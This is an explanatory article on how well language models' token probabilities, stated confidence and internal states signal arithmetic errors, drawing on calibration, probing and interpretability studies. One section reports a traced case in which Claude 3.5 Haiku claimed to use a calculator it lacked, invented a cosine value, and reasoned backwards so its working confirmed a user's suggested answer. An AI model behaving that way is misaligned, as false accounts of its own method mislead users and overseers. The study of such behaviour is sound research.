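A guess at 4,738 × 6,251 does little harm if the reader knows to check it. A model that gives a wrong answer, such as 29,217,238, may still contain information about how reliable that answer is. This information could be in the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the confidence the model states when asked, or the vectors inside the network. These signals often disagree, and the stated confidence, the only one most users see, tends to be the least reliable.

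### Calibration

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. Of all the answers to which a model gives 90 per cent, nine in ten should be correct. In general:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

Suppose three models each answer the same 100 products and get 80 of them right.

| Model | Confidence | Right answers | Calibrated | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
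| A | 80% on all 100 | 80 | yes | 0.16 |
| B | 95% on 80 answers, 20% on the other 20 | 76 of the 80, 4 of the 20 | yes | 0.07 |
| C | 99% on all 100 | 80 | no | 0.20 |

Model A is calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help identify the wrong answers. Model B's figures flag 20 answers, of which 16 are wrong. The mean squared error captures this difference. It is the average squared gap between each confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both better calibration and better separation of right answers from wrong ones lower the error.

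### The probability of a whole number

GPT-4's tokeniser splits 29617238 into 296, 172 and 38. The model writes this number only if it picks all three tokens in turn, so the probability of the number is a product:

P(29617238) = P(296) × P(172 after 296) × P(38 after 296|172)

If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36, even though each token may be the most likely choice at its step. If an eight-digit answer has one token per digit, each with a probability of 0.95, the probability of the whole answer is about 0.66.

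The calculation needs one more factor, the probability that the number then ends. Without it, the probability of the answer 2 would include the cases where the model goes on to write 20. Marques, Cesar and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning*, therefore end every answer with a line break and count the line break as a token. They add the logarithms of the probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. An earlier version of their software averaged the logarithms over the tokens, but they dropped this because the average doesn't give the probability of any event.

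When Gambardella and colleagues had two Llama 2 models multiply 592 by 392, the models wrote the final 4 of 232064 in only about 20 per cent of runs. Most often, they ended the number after five digits. Their low confidence in the last digit was therefore partly uncertainty about the length of the answer.

The product of the token probabilities can also be too low, because a model may split its probability between 29617238 and 29,617,238. Researchers can avoid this by asking the same question many times and counting how often each value comes up, however the model writes it.

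### Direct answers to maths problems

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used this method in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of their four question sets were mathematical. GSM8K contains primary-school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition problems. They sampled 50 replies to each question, treated the most common answer as the model's answer, and used its share of the 50 as the confidence.

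Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered immediately, even those with under a billion parameters. Their answers were often wrong, but when 30 per cent of a model's samples gave the same answer, that answer was right about 30 per cent of the time.

Training as an assistant often made the models' calibration worse, usually by making them overconfident. In one comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained on example replies were better calibrated than a version trained further on people's preferences between replies.

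Written working also worsened calibration on the maths problems, but it made base models underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, although many of the 50 attempts ended in a different answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good calibration to the training objective. Suppose a base model gives the same answer to a question 70 per cent of the time, but on questions like this such answers are right only 60 per cent of the time. Giving those answers slightly less probability would reduce the training loss, so ordinary training should already have made this easy adjustment. But the model can make it only if it can predict, before writing the first token, how its answers will be distributed. It often can when it answers at once, but not when the answer depends on working it has yet to write. To test this, they trained small add-ons to predict the distribution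 of answers from several Qwen2.5 base models on GSM8K. The models whose distributions were easier to predict were better calibrated.

These are word problems rather than bare sums, so some of the measured doubt comes from reading the question. Chat users also normally get a model that has had assistant training, though its probabilities can still be informative. In Singh and Strouse's tests, GPT-3.5 spread its probability widely when guessing the fourth digit, but hardly at all on the answers it got right.

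If a model is consistently overconfident, a simple correction may help. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a Qwen model gave its answer a probability above 99 per cent on 68.9 per cent of the English questions, but got only 65.6 per cent of those right. Dividing its logits by a single number, about 8.7, removed most of the calibration error. Finding that number requires questions with known answers, which are easy to produce for arithmetic.

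### Confidence in words

Researchers can ask a model how sure it is without having access to its probabilities. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to say how sure it was of its answers to arithmetic questions. They used about 10,000 additions and subtractions, each with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence figure. They then tested it on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208. The table gives the mean squared error in per cent, so lower is better.

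| Source of the confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Figure stated by the trained model | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens, no training | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| Probability of "True" after the answer, with training | 33.7 | 11.7 |
| One fixed figure for every question | 34.1 | 15.3 |

Stated confidence did best on questions with many right answers, because the token probabilities are split among those answers. On multiplication and division, where only one answer is right, stated confidence was no better than a fixed figure, and the plain token probabilities did much better.

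The training labels probably limited what the model could learn. Each label was GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of question, so even 10 × 10 = 100 could get a low confidence label if GPT-3 was usually bad at two-digit products. Such labels teach a model which types of question are hard for it, but not which individual answers are wrong.

Without special training, a model's stated confidence is usually far too high. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models had to decide, before starting each of 490 maths problems, whether to solve it or delegate it. Every model chose to solve more problems than it got right, and some chose to solve nearly all 490.

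Studies on other subjects show that a model's stated confidence can differ widely from its token probabilities on the same questions. On the hard ten-option test used in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities. Models also seem to be more confident in answers presented as their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the confidence that models gave to four options, only one of which could be right, totalled between 198 and 315 per cent when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135 and 243 per cent when they appeared as a user's.

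One reason for the mismatch may be that stated confidence comes from a separate step. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that changing a model's internal state just before it wrote an answer had no effect on the confidence it later stated, while changing the state just after the answer had a substantial effect. Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect an assessment of how well the finished answer fits the question, rather than the probabilities with which the model chose the tokens.

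### Predicting errors from the internal state

A probe can look for signs of an error without asking the model anything. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and examined its vectors at the equals sign. They predicted only the first digit of the answer, where most of the model's mistakes occurred. Their 800 sums included 400 for which the model got that digit wrong.

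In the last few layers, probes were about 92 per cent accurate at identifying the digit the model was about to write. Other probes identified the correct digit about as accurately, even though half of the model's answers were wrong. Detectors trained to predict whether the first digit would be right were more than 90 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Sun and colleagues found that the digits of both numbers were already readable in layer 5, while the correct answer became readable only much later. This is evidence against the possibility that the probes were doing the addition themselves. They conclude that the late layers contain partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the model doesn't fully use when it writes.

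A detector could also succeed by recognising hard sums. Baeumel and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B makes many of its first-digit mistakes when the tens column totals nine. Judging by their figures, flagging every such sum would be right about three times in four on a balanced set like this one. The detectors did better than that, so they probably used more than the tens total, but the experiment doesn't rule out that they were only recognising hard sums.

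*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution. The researchers studied two-digit sums and products in three older models, covering 1,330 combinations of model, layer, quantity and data treatment. They checked whether a probe could read the quantity, whether its values formed a clear shape, whether the shape belonged to that quantity rather than a related one, and whether changing it changed the answer. Only 46 combinations passed all four tests. They looked only at correct answers, so their results don't refute the error detectors.

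A detector can be useful even if nobody knows what it picks up. Sun and colleagues applied detectors trained on bare sums to written working for word problems, where each step had the form a + b = c. The detectors were still about 85 per cent accurate. Of 685 steps, the detector they chose flagged 178 that were wrong and 22 that were right. When they told the model that a flagged step looked suspicious and had it try again, it corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps and left all 22 right ones unchanged. Retrying left most of the flagged errors uncorrected, but a program could send the flagged steps to a calculator instead.

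False alarms would be a bigger problem for a more accurate model. If a model gets 95 of 100 first digits right, a detector that correctly classifies 90 per cent of both right and wrong digits will flag four or five of the five errors, but also nine or ten correct digits.

### Computing a sum but failing to check it

Models can also fail to notice errors in sums that they can do perfectly. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models short word problems with worked solutions and asked them whether each solution was valid. Each problem required adding two single-digit numbers with a two-digit total. Some faulty solutions had a wrong sum but the right final answer, such as "5 + 8 = 16" and a conclusion that Jane has 13 apples. Others repeated the wrong number in the conclusion, giving Jane 16 apples.

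The scores below count a problem only if the model accepted the correct solution and rejected the faulty one.

| Model | Computes the sum | Catches an error that causes a mismatch | Catches the same error repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 100% | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 100% | 89.5% | 41.0% |

The models mostly compared the two numbers in the solution rather than checking the sum. The model with extra mathematics training was the best at spotting when the two numbers differed, but the worst when the same error appeared in both.

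Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to a few attention heads in the lower and middle layers, which they call consistency heads. These heads attend strongly from one number to the other when their digits match. But the correct total becomes readable only in higher layers, too late for the comparison. To test this explanation, the researchers took the vector from layer 22 of Qwen2.5 1.5B at the first digit of the result and added it to layer 1 at the next digit. The model's accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points. Similar changes produced large gains in Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-3.

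A model that writes out its own result before judging someone else's should get a similar benefit, because the written digits become input to its first layer. It then only has to compare two numbers, which these models did much better. Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't test this, and they studied only very easy sums and models with under four billion parameters.

### The cosine and the square root

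The cases so far involve real calculations that sometimes go wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently didn't calculate. The problem required cos(23423), which the model can't work out directly. Claude said it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one, and gave a number. The trace of its features showed no sign of a calculation leading to that number.

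Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for whether it is true. They warn that their method is incomplete and could have missed some computation. For example, the model might favour certain digits because cosines of random numbers are most often close to 1 or −1.

In another version, the user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The problem involved multiplying the cosine by 5, and the trace showed that Claude worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and presenting that as the cosine. It then multiplied 0.8 by 5 to get 4, which made the working appear to confirm the user's answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Claude moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, Claude's working consistently ended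 at the new one.

The square root of 0.64 is also 0.8, but the trace showed that Claude had found the square root of 64. Changing the user's suggestion did not change the final answer, though Claude sometimes second-guessed itself.

Claude gave 0.8 with plausible working for both problems, but it calculated the quantity it claimed to be finding in only one of them. Checking the value wouldn't have made this obvious, since the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8. Claude's explanation wouldn't have helped either, just as its account of adding 36 and 59 didn't match the trace. Lindsey and colleagues chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they might find, so the examples show that such behaviour occurs but not how often.

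### When to write "roughly"

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that exact-looking figures, especially from machines, can imply precision that isn't there. A word such as "roughly" would help prevent this.

Models rarely hedge unless they are trained to. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a training method that compares a model's claims with many samples of its own replies, converts the level of agreement into a confidence, and adds a phrase that people associate with that probability. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that this training made the model's hedges match its confidence better. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a related attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on agreement between samples. The results were mixed. The planned experiment failed, and the researchers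 rescued the method only afterwards.

These methods deal with how likely a claim is to be true, which "probably" expresses, rather than how far off a number may be, which "roughly" expresses. Suppose a model's samples for 4,738 × 6,251 include 29,617,238, 29,217,238 and 29,597,238. The model should have little confidence in any one of these, but it could safely say that the product is between 29 and 30 million. To learn this, it would need training examples that round an answer to the digits on which its samples agree. Comparing samples won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, so the examples would also need to be checked with a calculator.

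Another difficulty is that a model writes "roughly" before it writes the number. A base model that answers immediately seems able to predict how its answers will vary, but the evaluation it uses to state its confidence forms only after the answer. It may therefore be easier to train a model to add a warning after the number, or to draft an answer first and then decide how many digits to report.
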